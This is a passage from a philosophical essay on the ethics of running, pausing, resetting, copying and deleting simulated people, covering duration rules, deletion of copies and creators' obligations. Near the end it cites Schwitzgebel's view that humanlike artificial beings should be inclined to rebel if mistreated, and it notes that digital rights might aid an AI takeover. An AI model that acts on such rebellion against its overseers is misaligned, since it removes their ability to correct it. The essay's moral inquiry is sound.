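| Slowing | No harm | No harm, unless a deadline on the outside clock cuts her life short | The same |
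| Pausing and resuming | No harm, unless she wakes to distress | No harm from the gap, though she may lose friends who kept running | The same, since she wakes fully connected to her past |
| Pausing and never resuming | No harm | As bad as death | As bad as death |
| Restoring an earlier save | No harm | Depends on how good the new future is | Slight for a few days, close to death for decades |
| Deleting one of two identical copies | No harm | None if the copies are one person, a whole future if they are two | Little, because the other copy carries on what she cares about |
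| Deleting the last copy | No harm | The whole good future | The whole good future, discounted where her connection to it is weak |

Slowing is the mildest of these. If Ana's whole world slows with her, she can't notice. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* finds 200 years at half speed intuitively no different from 100 years at normal speed. Subjective time is what matters to her, and Mogensen notes in *Welfare and felt duration* that it might vary dramatically between kinds of mind. But if the company's lease on its processors ends in ten years, she loses five years of subjective life when her speed is halved.

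Pausing and resuming a simulation resembles suspended animation. Nagel thinks that someone frozen for three hundred years would notice only a sharp break in his experiences, and that we shouldn't pity him as long as he doesn't lose any conscious life. He may wake to find his friends dead and the language changed, which is a real loss, but a simulator can avoid this by pausing everyone together.

If nobody ever resumes Ana, pausing her harms her as much as deleting her would. Nagel observes that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma that lasts twenty years and ends in death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests counting a frozen embryo as alive because it can still restart. By that standard, Ana's file might keep her alive for centuries, and a company could truthfully say that it had never killed anyone, but she would get nothing good from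 being alive unless she was running.

Restoring an earlier save is harder to classify. If the engineer loads Tuesday's save on Friday, the three days still happened, and any pleasure Ana took in them still counts towards her life. The restored Ana lacks only those days, so the loss seems about as bad as forgetting a long weekend. If the engineer instead goes back twenty years, to before Ana had her daughter, the restored woman doesn't know the child and may never have her. If she then enjoys another sixty years, the plain deprivation account may even imply that the reset was good for Ana, since her life as a whole now contains more good years. The time-relative account fits better, because the 45-year-old Ana is only weakly connected to a future that leaves out most of what she cares about.

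The extreme case is a reset to infancy. Nagel describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him like a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but Nagel thinks the adult he used to be has suffered a severe misfortune. Likewise, if Ana were reset to a toddler, the toddler's contentment would be poor evidence that nothing bad had happened to Ana.

A saved state also has a different history from an injured brain. Friday's Ana and the restored Ana both came from Tuesday's Ana, but Friday's Ana didn't cause the restored one, so they are more like two branches than two stages of one life. If similarity is enough for survival, this may not matter much for a three-day reset. Someone who thinks survival requires a causal link from Friday's Ana to the later one will say that even a three-day reset ended one branch and started another.

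Deleting the last copy takes away Ana's whole future on both the deprivation and the time-relative accounts. But the size of that loss alone doesn't determine how wrong the deletion is. McMahan describes a case in which someone kills a man who has one day left to live, which he would have spent lying in bed. The victim loses very little, but the killing still seems seriously wrong, and McMahan attributes this to a failure to respect him as an autonomous person. If Ana has asked the company not to delete her, the company can't justify deleting her just by showing that she would lose little.

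### When a decaying file harms the person in it

Suppose the company pauses Ana in 2190, promises to resume her, and puts her file on a shelf. Nobody reads it, and by 2240 it has decayed beyond recovery. It isn't obvious when this harmed her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julian Lamont answers that a deprivation happens when some event ensures that the person won't get a good that was otherwise available. For Ana, that event might be the decay itself or the scrapping, in 2215, of the last machine that could run her. The encyclopedia's reason for doubting this kind of answer is that someone who catches an infection is worse off later, when he is ill, not when he catches it.

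Others, including Neil Feit and Ben Bradley, hold that a dead person is worse off during the years she would have enjoyed. The usual objection is that a corpse has no level of wellbeing, not even zero, so it cannot be worse off. This objection is weaker for Ana between 2190 and 2240. She could still resume, so arguably she is like a dreamless sleeper, whose wellbeing is zero when it could have been higher. After 2240 the objection applies to her as much as to anyone.

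Nagel thinks the harm needn't have a date. He points out that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though not at any particular time. Likewise, Ana's life as a whole is worse than it would have been if the company had kept its promise, which seems enough to say the company harmed her. But a harm without a date would be an awkward basis for a rule, because at any time before 2240 the company can say it still intends to resume her, and afterwards Ana no longer exists to complain. A rule would therefore have to set a latest date for resuming her.

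The decay might also add very little to the harm. If the company's board decided in 2192 never to resume anyone, Ana had already lost nearly everything through that decision, and the decay removed only the chance that a later board would reverse it.

### Whether two identical runs contain twice the experience

*Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* begins with a choice between running one simulation of oneself for a hundred years and running two identical ones for the same time. One reply is that the second run is useful as insurance in case an accident destroys one machine, but this doesn't show that two successful runs are better than one.

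In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks how many streams of experience there are when two brains are in exactly the same state. There are two on the view he calls Duplication, and only one on the view he calls Unification. He leaves personal identity aside, because one person might have two identical experiences at once.

Bostrom's main argument against Unification, the view that each possible experience occurs only once however many brains have it, is about pain. If it were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and the pain would give nobody a reason not to make the copy. Bostrom finds that hard to accept. He also thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably already exists somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any new suffering, because each painful experience would already be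 taking place in some distant galaxy. Unification would also make it hard to learn from measurements. In an infinite universe, some observers misread the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. Normally we can say that correct readings are far more common, but we couldn't say so if each possible experience occurred only once.

These arguments rely on unwelcome consequences, which a determined defender of Unification could accept. The argument about pain still seems strong, because a torturer who runs a victim on a thousand machines is hardly excused by keeping them perfectly synchronised.

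Bostrom also asks when one computer becomes two. He imagines slicing every wire of a computer lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of the wires doesn't create a second computer, and neither does moving the halves apart once they are insulated from each other. The insulation must create it, because only then could each half respond to a different input. So a machine that duplicates each tiny component but merges the results at every step still runs one mind, while two independent machines run two, even if they never differ. A company that mirrors Ana on a second computer for safety may therefore unintentionally double her experience. Bostrom argues that if the insulation is leaky or the components are unreliable, the quantity of experience could be a fraction, so that a pain might occur 0.3 times while feeling the same.

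In *Replication Ethics* (2017), Adrian Kent asks what extra runs of the same emulated life would be worth. In his example, Alice, Bob and other 21-year-olds are dying, and there is just time to scan their brains. A laboratory can run the same life of Alice several times or run that many different people once each. The lives would be equally good, nobody outside would observe them, and Alice's runs would be identical and unaware of each other. Kent sees no reason to care whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another. He finds it much harder to decide whether repeating Alice's life is as good as running Bob and the others once each.

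Kent considers replication futility, the view that running Alice's life again adds no value. A weaker view, replication inferiority, is that repeating her life is worth less than running different people. Kent can't give up the intuition that it is less good to create a universe with a billion identical Alices than one with a billion different people. He also says he might be happy to be promised an extra year of emulated life, but his gratitude on learning of identical runs of the same year would be "at best muted". Fairness could be another reason to run different people, because otherwise Alice gets every life and Bob gets none.

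Duplication doesn't refute Kent, because he allows that the repeated lives might be distinct and still add no value. Bostrom is counting experiences, while Kent is asking whether each additional one is as valuable as the first. Bostrom's examples also involve pain, whereas Kent's involve good lives, and the intuition about gratitude doesn't carry over to pain. Someone who learned that a year of torture would run a thousand times could reasonably be horrified by the number. Repeated suffering may count in full while repeated happiness counts for less, perhaps because part of what we value in good lives is their variety. This view needs more defence than either paper gives it, but a simulator who accepted it would have a strong reason not to repeat painful runs and only a weak reason to repeat pleasant ones.

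Kent argues that if an identical repeat of a life adds nothing, a nearly identical one can add hardly anything. His example is a glitch that briefly changes the shade of one pixel in one of Alice's lives. He worries that an AI told to maximise the number of distinct lives would make trivial variations on whichever life needs the fewest resources to run. He also warns against applying the idea to people now alive, because calling a group's lives too similar to count separately would be a thinly disguised way of dehumanising the group.

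### A rule that protects only the last copy

Suppose a law forbids deleting the last copy of a simulated person but allows deleting the others. A company runs a thousand identical Anas and deletes 999 of them. If similarity is what matters, the remaining Ana carries on nearly everything the others cared about, and the deletions resemble turning off spare machines. If each run has its own subject, the company has ended 999 people without breaking the law. On either view, if Duplication is true, the deletions prevent 999 of every thousand future hours of experience, though on Kent's futility view those hours would have added nothing.

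The law becomes much weaker once the copies differ. A company could save Ana on her first day, run her for forty years, delete the forty-year version and point out that a copy remains. That harms Ana as the twenty-year reset did, but takes twice as many years from her, and the remaining copy isn't running. A better law would specify how recent the surviving copy has to be and require somebody to run it.

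Forbidding the deletion of any copy would go too far the other way. At one to three petabytes a brain, nightly backups of one person would fill roughly 365 to 1,095 petabytes a year, unless the company stored only the changes. Most of those backups would never be run, so nobody would have experienced anything in them. A law could let the company delete a backup that it has never run separately, as long as a more recent version of the same person is safe. It could still protect any copy that has begun to have its own experiences.

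Like Aaronson's principle, a last-copy rule doesn't restrict how a simulator treats people while they run. It also doesn't limit how many copies a simulator may start.

### Whether one happy person can replace another

Suppose the company deletes Ana and uses the same processors to start Bea, who will be as happy as Ana would have been, for just as long. Total happiness stays the same, so a utilitarian who looks only at totals, and ignores side effects such as frightening Ana's neighbours, has no reason to object.

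Two of McMahan's cases count against this. You can either save a stranger of 60, who will then live to 80, or arrange that a person who lives to 80 comes into existence instead of a different person who would die at 60. Both options require the same sacrifice from you, and each adds twenty good years. Parfit's No-Difference View implies that you have equally strong reasons to do either. McMahan thinks most people would say the reason to save the stranger is stronger, because failing to save him is worse for him, whereas nobody is worse off if the longer-lived person never exists. By the same reasoning, deleting Ana frustrates her interest in going on, while never starting Bea would not frustrate anyone's interest.

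McMahan thinks this difference is much smaller for suffering. Preventing an existing person's agony seems only somewhat more important, if at all, than creating someone who won't suffer agony instead of someone who will. So a simulator can't excuse a painful simulation by saying that its inhabitants don't exist yet.

Peter Singer defended a limited form of replaceability in *Practical Ethics*. He distinguished merely sentient beings, which don't think of themselves as having a future, from self-aware beings, which do. If a merely sentient animal dies painlessly and an equally happy one takes its place, Singer thought, the new animal's pleasure can make up for the loss. A self-aware being has plans and wants to go on living, and another being's pleasure doesn't satisfy those desires. On this view, the company may not replace Ana, because she is self-aware, but it may painlessly replace her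 simulated goldfish with an equally happy one.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in a 1980 review that the distinction doesn't protect people. If killing Ana is wrong because it thwarts her preferences, then creating Bea and satisfying Bea's preferences should make up for it. Singer replied that an unsatisfied preference is like a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit, so Bea's satisfied preferences can't offset Ana's thwarted ones. But hardly anyone gets everything they want, so on this view almost every new life is a net loss, which counts against having children at all. Singer saw the problem and compared life to a journey instead. Stopping a traveller halfway wastes the hope and effort she has already put in, while never setting out wastes nothing. The comparison captures something that adding up preferences leaves out, but it mostly restates the intuition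 that Ana matters more than a possible Bea rather than explaining it.

Other critics think Singer gives merely sentient beings too little protection. Michael Lockwood imagined a firm called Disposapup, which supplies families with puppies, painlessly kills them when the family goes on holiday, and provides new ones afterwards. A firm selling simulated puppies could do this with a single command. Many people recoil even if the puppies never suffer, and the deprivation account helps to explain why, because a puppy can lose a good future without being able to think about it. On the time-relative account, the puppy's loss is smaller than Ana's but not zero. This account also avoids Singer's sharp line, which is hard to draw when self-awareness develops gradually, and which makes a boy born last week in Ana's world as replaceable as the puppies.

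A sharp line would also give simulators an incentive to design around it. A company that wanted workers it could replace at will might build minds that are intelligent and cheerful but never think about next week. Deleting them would not thwart any plans. Removing someone's ability to care about her future to make her disposable seems to be a further wrong, though it is hard to say who is wronged if she never had that ability.

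Copies make the harm of deletion harder to judge. Suppose two identical simulations of Ana are running in lockstep, and the company deletes one to make room for Bea. On Kent's view this may improve the world, because it replaces a duplicate with someone new. If what matters in survival is that someone similar enough continues, Ana loses almost nothing. But if each run has its own subject, the deleted Ana loses her whole future, just as she would if she had been the only one.

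## How long a simulated life would have to last

Under a minimum-duration rule, the company could not delete Ana to make room for Bea until Ana had run for a stated time. The rule has to specify whether that means calendar time or time as Ana experiences it. Suppose a law requires ten calendar years. A company that runs Ana at a thousand times normal speed then owes her 10,000 years of subjective time. If it runs her at a thousandth of normal speed, it owes her less than four days, so a company that wanted to comply cheaply would choose the slow speed.

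Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain. It finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a dropped coffee mug is still falling, because one second outside is about 17 minutes to it. They ask whether a four-year prison sentence for such a mind should last four calendar years, which would be 4,000 subjective years, or four subjective years, which would be over in a day and a half. Their principle of subjective rate of time holds that where the length of an experience matters morally in its own right, its subjective length is what counts. They acknowledge that they don't argue for this principle. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies it to length of life, and measures the well-being gained from extra life in subjective years.

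### Whether felt time is what matters

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts the principle. He asks what makes a long pain worse than a short one of the same intensity. He first rules out beliefs about time, because someone who was in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. If subjective length matters, it must be because of how the experience feels, and Mogensen examines two accounts of that feeling.

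On one account, time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts race during it. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, but it would then be worse because of its intensity, not because of how long it seemed to last.

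On the other account, experience is a series of separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it takes up more frames. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and counting frames would give absurd results for it. If each frame is instead a brief flash of consciousness followed by an unconscious gap, extra frames could fill more of the gaps with pain, but the pain would then be worse because it takes up more clock time. So if a flash lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, extra frames can multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. When flashes and gaps are equally long, that is a factor of two, far less than a thousand.

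Many people still think subjective time must be what matters because of cases like Mogensen's Simone. Tiny probes record everything her nervous system does from birth to death, and engineers later run the recording as a simulation, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Her life seems equally good each time, since she can't tell the difference. Mogensen replies that whether she can tell the difference depends on which moments we compare. Half an hour after the start, the fast Simone is middle-aged and the slow one is a newborn. Their experiences match only if we pair moments by subjective time, which already assumes that subjective time is what matters.

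Allowing any pairing that makes the moments match doesn't help either. A mind with almost no memory might feel a steady pain for one second, and a similar mind might feel it for two. If we pair moment t in the short pain with moment 2t in the long one, the two moments in each pair feel the same, but the longer pain still seems worse.

Mogensen concludes that felt duration is irrelevant in itself to how well a life goes. He finds the view that clock time counts instead more plausible than it first looks, but he doesn't claim that it follows from his conclusion, and he allows that neither may be fundamental. He also admits that the intuition that felt duration matters in itself is hard to give up.

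The intuition that felt duration matters is strongest when felt time and clock time differ a lot. If only clock time mattered, a company that ran a century of torment in an hour would have inflicted only an hour's worth of pain. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeals to intuitions of this kind. A post on the blog Vaccha responds to the argument that ten minutes of pain by the clock is more pain than five. It replies that more pain is worse if all else is equal, but here the sufferers are running at different speeds, and the dispute is about whether that matters. Neither reply explains why felt duration should matter, so neither meets Mogensen's challenge to those who defend the view.

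A minimum-duration rule probably doesn't need the explanation. Simone has the same number of birthdays, conversations and working days at every speed, and a rule could count those by defining a subjective year as the amount of processing an ordinary brain does in a year. Mogensen himself suggests that long pains might be bad because of some deeper property that all runs of the same computation share. His paper is also mainly about sensations, while a minimum is partly meant to give people time to do things. Writing a novel takes the same number of simulated working days at any speed.

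### What the minimum is for

Choosing the subjective clock doesn't tell anyone how many years to write down. That depends on what the minimum is supposed to achieve.

A guaranteed minimum lifespan might be there so that people can finish what they start. In *What counts as death*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, the writer considers teleportation and finds that he cares about his projects, his relationships and his future interactions with the world. But projects vary in length. Ana might need three years to write a novel and eighteen to raise her daughter, and she would never finish tending a garden. Most people also begin new projects before the old ones are done, so a rule that waited for all of them would never expire. If the rule waited for only one, the company could delete Ana as soon as her novel was published.

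A simulator could also make people whose projects take very little time. Shulman and Bostrom point out that somebody could design a digital mind whose preference is that a particular red button gets pressed at least once, and it could achieve its life's ambition in a second. Concern for people's projects is a better reason to tell them in advance how long they will live than to guarantee them any particular number of years. If Ana knows from the start that she has fifteen years, she can choose projects that fit in that time.

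Another possible purpose is to give simulated people a normal human lifespan. Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to delete "obsolete" minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. The deleted minds would be mature adults who had existed only briefly but could have lived for a very long time. If dying young is a great deprivation, or is unfair when others live long lives, they would have a strong claim to more time or to some other compensation.

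This purpose suggests a figure of about eighty years. It is less clear whether the emulated schoolteacher, if she died at 74, would be owed six more years or another eighty. The figure also reflects how quickly human bodies wear out, which is irrelevant to Ana. If the concern is deprivation, Ana's eighty-first year is worth as much to her as her eightieth. If it is fairness, the answer depends on whom we compare her with, since eighty years is generous if most people run for an afternoon but meagre if some run for millennia. Eighty is therefore a convention, like voting at eighteen, but a defensible one, because it offers simulated people roughly the lifespan their makers can expect.

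The minimum might instead be there to make the life worth starting. Suppose good years can cancel bad ones, which many people deny. If a person's first life is bad by a total of D, and each later year is good by g, the life breaks even after

$$T=\frac{D}{g}$$

further years. Twelve years at −2 each, followed by years worth 0.5 each, would need 48 of the later years. A pleasant afternoon needs no extension at all, because D is zero. And if the later years are bad too, no length is enough and each extra year makes things worse. So this purpose gives a different figure for every life, and the figure depends on quality at least as much as on time.

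### A copy made for an afternoon's work

Suppose Ana copies herself at one o'clock, the copy spends four hours on her tax return, and the company deletes the copy at five. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulations, or ems, where this is routine. According to the book's website, most ems would be temporary copies that end after a short task. Hanson calls these copies spurs.

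If every copy had to run for at least eighty years, the company would have to run this one for about 175,000 times as long as the tax return took. The company would stop making such copies. That wouldn't harm the copies it never made, but it would be a large and needless loss if ending a spur is harmless.

In a talk on the book, Hanson says he will ignore whether an em is conscious and whether it is "me". Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". The complaint has some force here, because it is hard to say what the copy loses without taking a view on both questions.

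In a 2016 blog post, Hanson argued that the ending of a spur, a temporary copy made to do some work, is similar to forgetting a party. The blog Nintil reconstructs his argument in order to reject it. If you forget a party because of a pill or too much drink, hardly anyone would say that somebody died. Hanson connects this to the spur with a case in between, in which the original sleeps in an archive while the copy works, and wakes when the copy has ended. That resembles a person who went far away, did something and forgot it.

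Nintil replies that in the forgotten trip one person goes and comes back, whereas in the archive case one line of experience sleeps and another stops. The two cases look alike only to someone who already thinks of a person as a pattern of information, so that copying makes the person larger and deleting a copy makes them smaller.

A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias objected to the pill because, after ordinary memory loss, this morning's brain is still a continuation of last night's. To match the spur, the pill would have to store the brain's state before the party and restore it afterwards, so that a person who took it halfway through a sentence would finish that sentence the next morning. The reader thought this was the same as the copying case.

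For a simulated person, though, the strange pill exists, because resetting Ana from Friday to Tuesday has the same effect. The three-day reset might be a small loss to her or the end of a branch of her life, and whichever it is, the same is true of the spur. Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* offers an intermediate position, that death and its importance come in degrees. The party comparison mostly helps people notice which of these views they already hold, and doesn't settle which is right.

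It also takes the standpoint of whoever wakes up the next morning. At five minutes to five, the copy has finished the return. She remembers her daughter, and she may have had a thought that afternoon that the other Ana will never have. In the discussion on Overcoming Bias, she is supposed to ask, "Do I want to remember this?" One reader asked who the "I" in that question is, and couldn't see why any em would choose to end rather than continue. Another thought ems might see ending as stopping one branch from diverging further, and that their society might make it taboo for a copy to claim a lifespan of her own.

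A third reader suggested that selection among ems could favour a willingness to die, as it has in honeybees. This prediction may well be right, since firms would copy the people who least resisted dying at the end of the workday. Selection would explain why the copies accept death, but it wouldn't show that they lose nothing by dying. Nintil doubts that a copy would even do the work just because the person she was copied from wanted it done.

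The copy remembers agreeing to this at one o'clock. It was her own decision, made with full knowledge of the plan, so it should count for something. But she is the one who will end, and people can usually withdraw consent to their own deaths. A rule could therefore allow task copies on condition that somebody asks them again at the end and lets them stay if they want to. Some of Hanson's readers hoped that ems could instead merge a copy's memories back into the original, though another expected that engineers of that era wouldn't be able to do it.

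### Retirement at slow speed

Hanson proposes that a copy who wants to keep living could retire at a slower speed. Shulman and Bostrom cite his estimate that doubling an emulation's speed takes close to double the hardware. If this also holds at low speeds, a copy running at a thousandth of normal speed needs about a thousandth of the processing power. She would experience nearly nine hours per calendar year.

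Running her this slowly is cheap per calendar year, but not per year of her life. Ten subjective years would take as much processing as they would at normal speed, spread over 10,000 calendar years, and the company would have to keep her in memory throughout. In Hanson's economy, which might double every month, spreading out the cost is almost as good as reducing it, because a small fund could grow fast enough to pay for the rest. In a slower economy, someone would have to keep the promise for longer than any institution has lasted, and if the company failed after fifty years, she would have lived for about eighteen subjective days.

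In slow retirement, each pleasant day would last almost three years by the calendar, but retirees would still get only one day's worth of walks and conversation, so few would value the extra time. Slow retirement would look much better if clock time were what mattered, because each day would then count as almost three years without any extra processing.

A rule can prevent a simulation from being slowed indefinitely by combining a minimum subjective duration with a calendar deadline. For example, a rule requiring ten subjective years within a century means the simulation must run at an average of at least a tenth of normal speed.

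### Letting people leave

A rule that counts only years could trap Ana in a wretched retirement. Adding a condition about her quality of life would help, but if poor quality simply released the company from its duty, a company short of money would have a reason to let it decline. The rule should first require the company to fix the problem.

The other remedy is to give the simulated person a right to leave, so that the minimum binds only the simulator. The company must offer Ana thirty years, and she may decline any part of them. She could leave without being deleted, either by moving to a different environment or by asking the company to pause her and wake her later in better conditions to see whether she has changed her mind.

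Ana can use this right only if she knows she has it. In a simulation built to forecast human behaviour, telling the inhabitants that they can leave would spoil the forecast. An inhabitant who says she wishes she were dead isn't making an informed request to leave, because she doesn't know there is an operator who could grant it. The right may therefore work in an afterlife phase but be mostly unavailable in the first life, where the suffering is likely to be.

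If Ana runs at a thousand times normal speed and the company takes a week to consider her request, she waits nineteen years for the answer. Any deadline for replying has to be measured in her subjective time, or the company has to slow or pause her while it decides.

A simulator could also abuse the right by making retirement dull or lonely until people asked to go, as an employer can make a job unpleasant to avoid paying redundancy. Or it could rerun the conversation until Ana said yes, so somebody outside the company would need a record of every run. Infants and simulated dogs can't ask to leave. They would depend entirely on the quality condition and on a person outside the simulation who checked it and could act for them.

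## Whether creating a person entitles the creator to set the terms

Outside checks and decades of retirement cost money, and a company could argue that requiring them would hurt simulated people. Suppose the company can afford to run Ana for the fifteen years in which her work as a clerk covers her costs. She enjoys those years, and then the company painlessly deletes her. A law requiring thirty years of retirement would triple the processing she needs, and under that law the company would never have started her. Under a laxer law she gets fifteen good years, and neither she nor anyone else is worse off, so the company concludes that it has wronged nobody.

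If this argument is sound, it counts against nearly every guarantee, because nearly every guarantee makes simulations more expensive. It applies only to people whose lives are worth living, so it doesn't excuse a simulated hell.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

The company is relying on the non-identity problem, best known from Derek Parfit's work. In one of his cases, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. Most people think she should wait several years, for the child's sake. But if she waited, she would have a different child, from a different egg, so waiting would not benefit the child she would have had at fourteen. If that child's life is worth living, it is hard to say whom her decision harms.

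The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the general form of the problem. Who comes to exist depends on exactly when and how they are conceived, and small changes in what people do beforehand affect both. Many people also believe, in Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone", which philosophers call the person-affecting intuition. Together these seem to imply that a community may use up its natural resources and leave its distant descendants much poorer. Conservation would have changed who met whom and when they conceived, so after a couple of centuries entirely different people would have been alive. The descendants can't complain that depletion made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Few people can believe that this makes the depletion acceptable.

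A simulated history would be just as sensitive. If a simulator changed the rainfall in a world's first century, different people would be born in its tenth, and they would have no better complaint about the rainfall than the future people in Parfit's example have about depletion. But an ending comes last, so adding thirty years of retirement after Ana's job, or an afterlife phase after her death, changes nothing before it, including her conception. With the same starting state and the same random numbers, the same Ana lives the same fifteen years, whichever ending the company has planned. (If the inhabitants knew about the guarantee, they might behave differently and have different children, but the simulator needn't tell them.) So a longer or better ending can be better for that same person, in a way that waiting can't be better for the girl's child.

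The company can still say that it wouldn't have paid for Ana if it had had to give her a retirement. The encyclopedia describes a reply by the philosopher Melinda Roberts, who compares what a person got with what the makers could have given, regardless of what they would have done. This comparison is harder to make for human children, because the chance of conceiving the same child under a better policy is tiny. Roberts argues that the chance was just as tiny, beforehand, under the policy that produced the child, so the odds don't favor either policy. Critics dispute this. Ana doesn't need the argument about chances, because the company has her starting state on file and could run her with either ending.

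If the company can't afford Ana's retirement, this comparison doesn't help her. But after fifteen years, when Ana already exists, the company must decide whether to delete her or let her continue, and continuing would be better for her if good years lie ahead. So the argument excuses, at most, starting her on poor terms, not deleting her later.

The argument is weaker still for the emulated schoolteacher, who was alive before the company had anything to do with her. Even if she would have stayed dead without the company, bringing her back doesn't entitle it to harm her later, just as rescuing a swimmer doesn't entitle a lifeguard to drown her.

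### The debt to a maker

The company might reply that Ana's life and deletion came as a package. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) discuss this kind of reply in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, where they call it the Objection from Existential Debt. In their example, someone spends $1,000 building a robot with human-level intelligence and emotions, and $10 a month maintaining it. After a couple of years, the owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it is as worthy of continued existence as he is. The owner calls it an ingrate, saying it owes its whole life to him and should be thankful for the time it has had.

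People sometimes defend eating humanely raised meat in the same way. A rancher gives a steer a happy life before killing it, and would never have raised it otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure how well this defence works for animals, but they reject it for beings like us. They imagine a couple who have a son and give him eight happy years. On his ninth birthday, the parents decide they would rather buy a boat. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. The parents say they wouldn't have had him if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that the boy in some sense owes his existence to his parents, but deny that this is "a callable debt" that the parents could collect by killing him.

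The company would have to find a relevant difference between Ana and the boy. Both are helpless, and Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that nobody can ask a simulated person beforehand whether she accepts such dependence. Cost is a better candidate. People can do without a boat or a magazine, whereas Ana might cost a fortune to run. We might forgive parents who lost everything and couldn't feed their son, though we still wouldn't let them kill him. The comparison therefore supports a firm duty not to delete Ana for convenience, and a weaker duty to keep paying for her after the money has gone. It is also a reason to set money aside before starting a simulated person.

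Parents' support usually ends when the child can earn a living. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly say that a maker must support an AI or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory existence. To live independently, Ana would need a way to pay for a computer to run on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests letting digital people own property, make contracts and bring claims against humans who injure them, though it warns that some rights could also make it easier for digital minds to take over. With an income and a right to keep it, Ana could rent her own processors, and the company could stop supporting her without ending her life.

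Schwitzgebel and Garza go further and argue that makers owe their creations more than they owe human strangers, because a maker is responsible for the creature's existence and often for its character, perhaps even for how happy it is by default. This complicates Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle that a being's origin makes no difference to its moral status. On Schwitzgebel and Garza's view, Ana's origin doesn't weaken her claim on the world, but it does give her an extra claim on the company.

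A simulator's powers are so great that if the inhabitants of a simulated world had a word for "god", the word might literally refer to the simulator. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that such a simulator would have the obligations of a god, probably including an obligation to make sure the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly. They assume that gods have obligations to their creatures, which some religious traditions deny, and they limit their conclusion to finite gods.

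The word "needlessly" leaves the simulator a lot of discretion. An analyst running a wargame could say that the simulated bone cancer was needed for an accurate forecast. We wouldn't accept that excuse from a parent who gave a child cancer, so if the simulator is anything like a parent, the customer's need for a forecast isn't a good enough reason. Neither the comparison to a parent nor the one to a god shows that the simulator owes simulated people an afterlife, because good parents don't owe their children paradise and people have never agreed on what a god owes.

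### A child sold before birth

The company could try to strengthen its position by setting the terms before creating Ana, so that she begins life under a fifteen-year contract. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Kavka (1982) considered a much worse contract. A wealthy man pays a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave. The child suffers but still has a life worth living, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have had a different child or none. Kavka still called what the couple did outrageous.

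The buyer has less of an excuse than the couple, because when he receives the child, the child already exists and would be better off free. The contract gives him no right over someone who never signed it. A company that creates Ana on bad terms does what the couple did, and when it enforces those terms, it also does what the buyer did.

It is harder to explain what the couple did wrong. One suggestion is that they violated the child's right not to be a slave, and that violating a right can wrong someone without making them worse off. In James Woodward's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him.

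Parfit objected that the child may be glad to be alive, in which case perhaps we can treat the right as waived. We reason similarly when an unconscious patient needs urgent heart surgery and can't consent to it.

This objection is much weaker when the maker can choose what the creature will be glad about. A company could design clerks who are delighted to stop after fifteen years, and their lack of regret would show only that the design had worked. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about the temptation to build AIs that want from the start to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. In *Humanlike*, a book draft, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should instead be both able and inclined to rebel if someone mistreats them. The milder standards in *Preparing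 for the Intelligence Explosion* are that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave their circumstances.

The appeal to rights may also condemn too many people. Suppose a couple are slaves with no hope of escape, and any child they have will be a slave too. Few of us would say that they wrong their child by having one. Some philosophers therefore locate the wrong in exploitation. The couple in Kavka's case sell their child into slavery for $50,000, while the enslaved couple gain nothing from their child's slavery. By this test, a charity that runs a simulated person for fifteen years because it can't afford more may be innocent, even if a company that does the same and keeps the savings is not. But the test misses wrongs that profit nobody. A hobbyist who starts a simulated world on a machine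 due for scrapping, and doesn't bother to make other arrangements, isn't exploiting the inhabitants but still seems to treat them badly.

A few philosophers accept that the couple did nothing wrong. David Boonin holds this view when the resulting life is worth living. He suggests we misjudge such cases because a low quality of life is usually a sign that somebody made the person worse off, and we struggle to remember that these cases are exceptions. But according to the encyclopedia, people who clearly distinguish having a low quality of life from being made worse off still think the depletion is wrong.

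David Heyd goes further and thinks that creating someone can't wrong them, even if their life is terrible, because it makes no sense to compare existing with never existing. Some of what he writes suggests that this holds even if the creators could have given the same child a better life, because until they act they control whether there will be a child at all. A simulator who adopted this view could build a hell and claim to have wronged no one, despite knowing beforehand that someone would be tormented in it.

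### The Golden Rule

So far the company has claimed only that it is permitted to create people like Ana. The Golden Rule seems to give it a reason to do so. Most of us wouldn't exchange our lives, including the suffering, for never having existed. If we should treat others as we would want to be treated, then perhaps we should create people who will have lives like ours, even if those lives include bone cancer.

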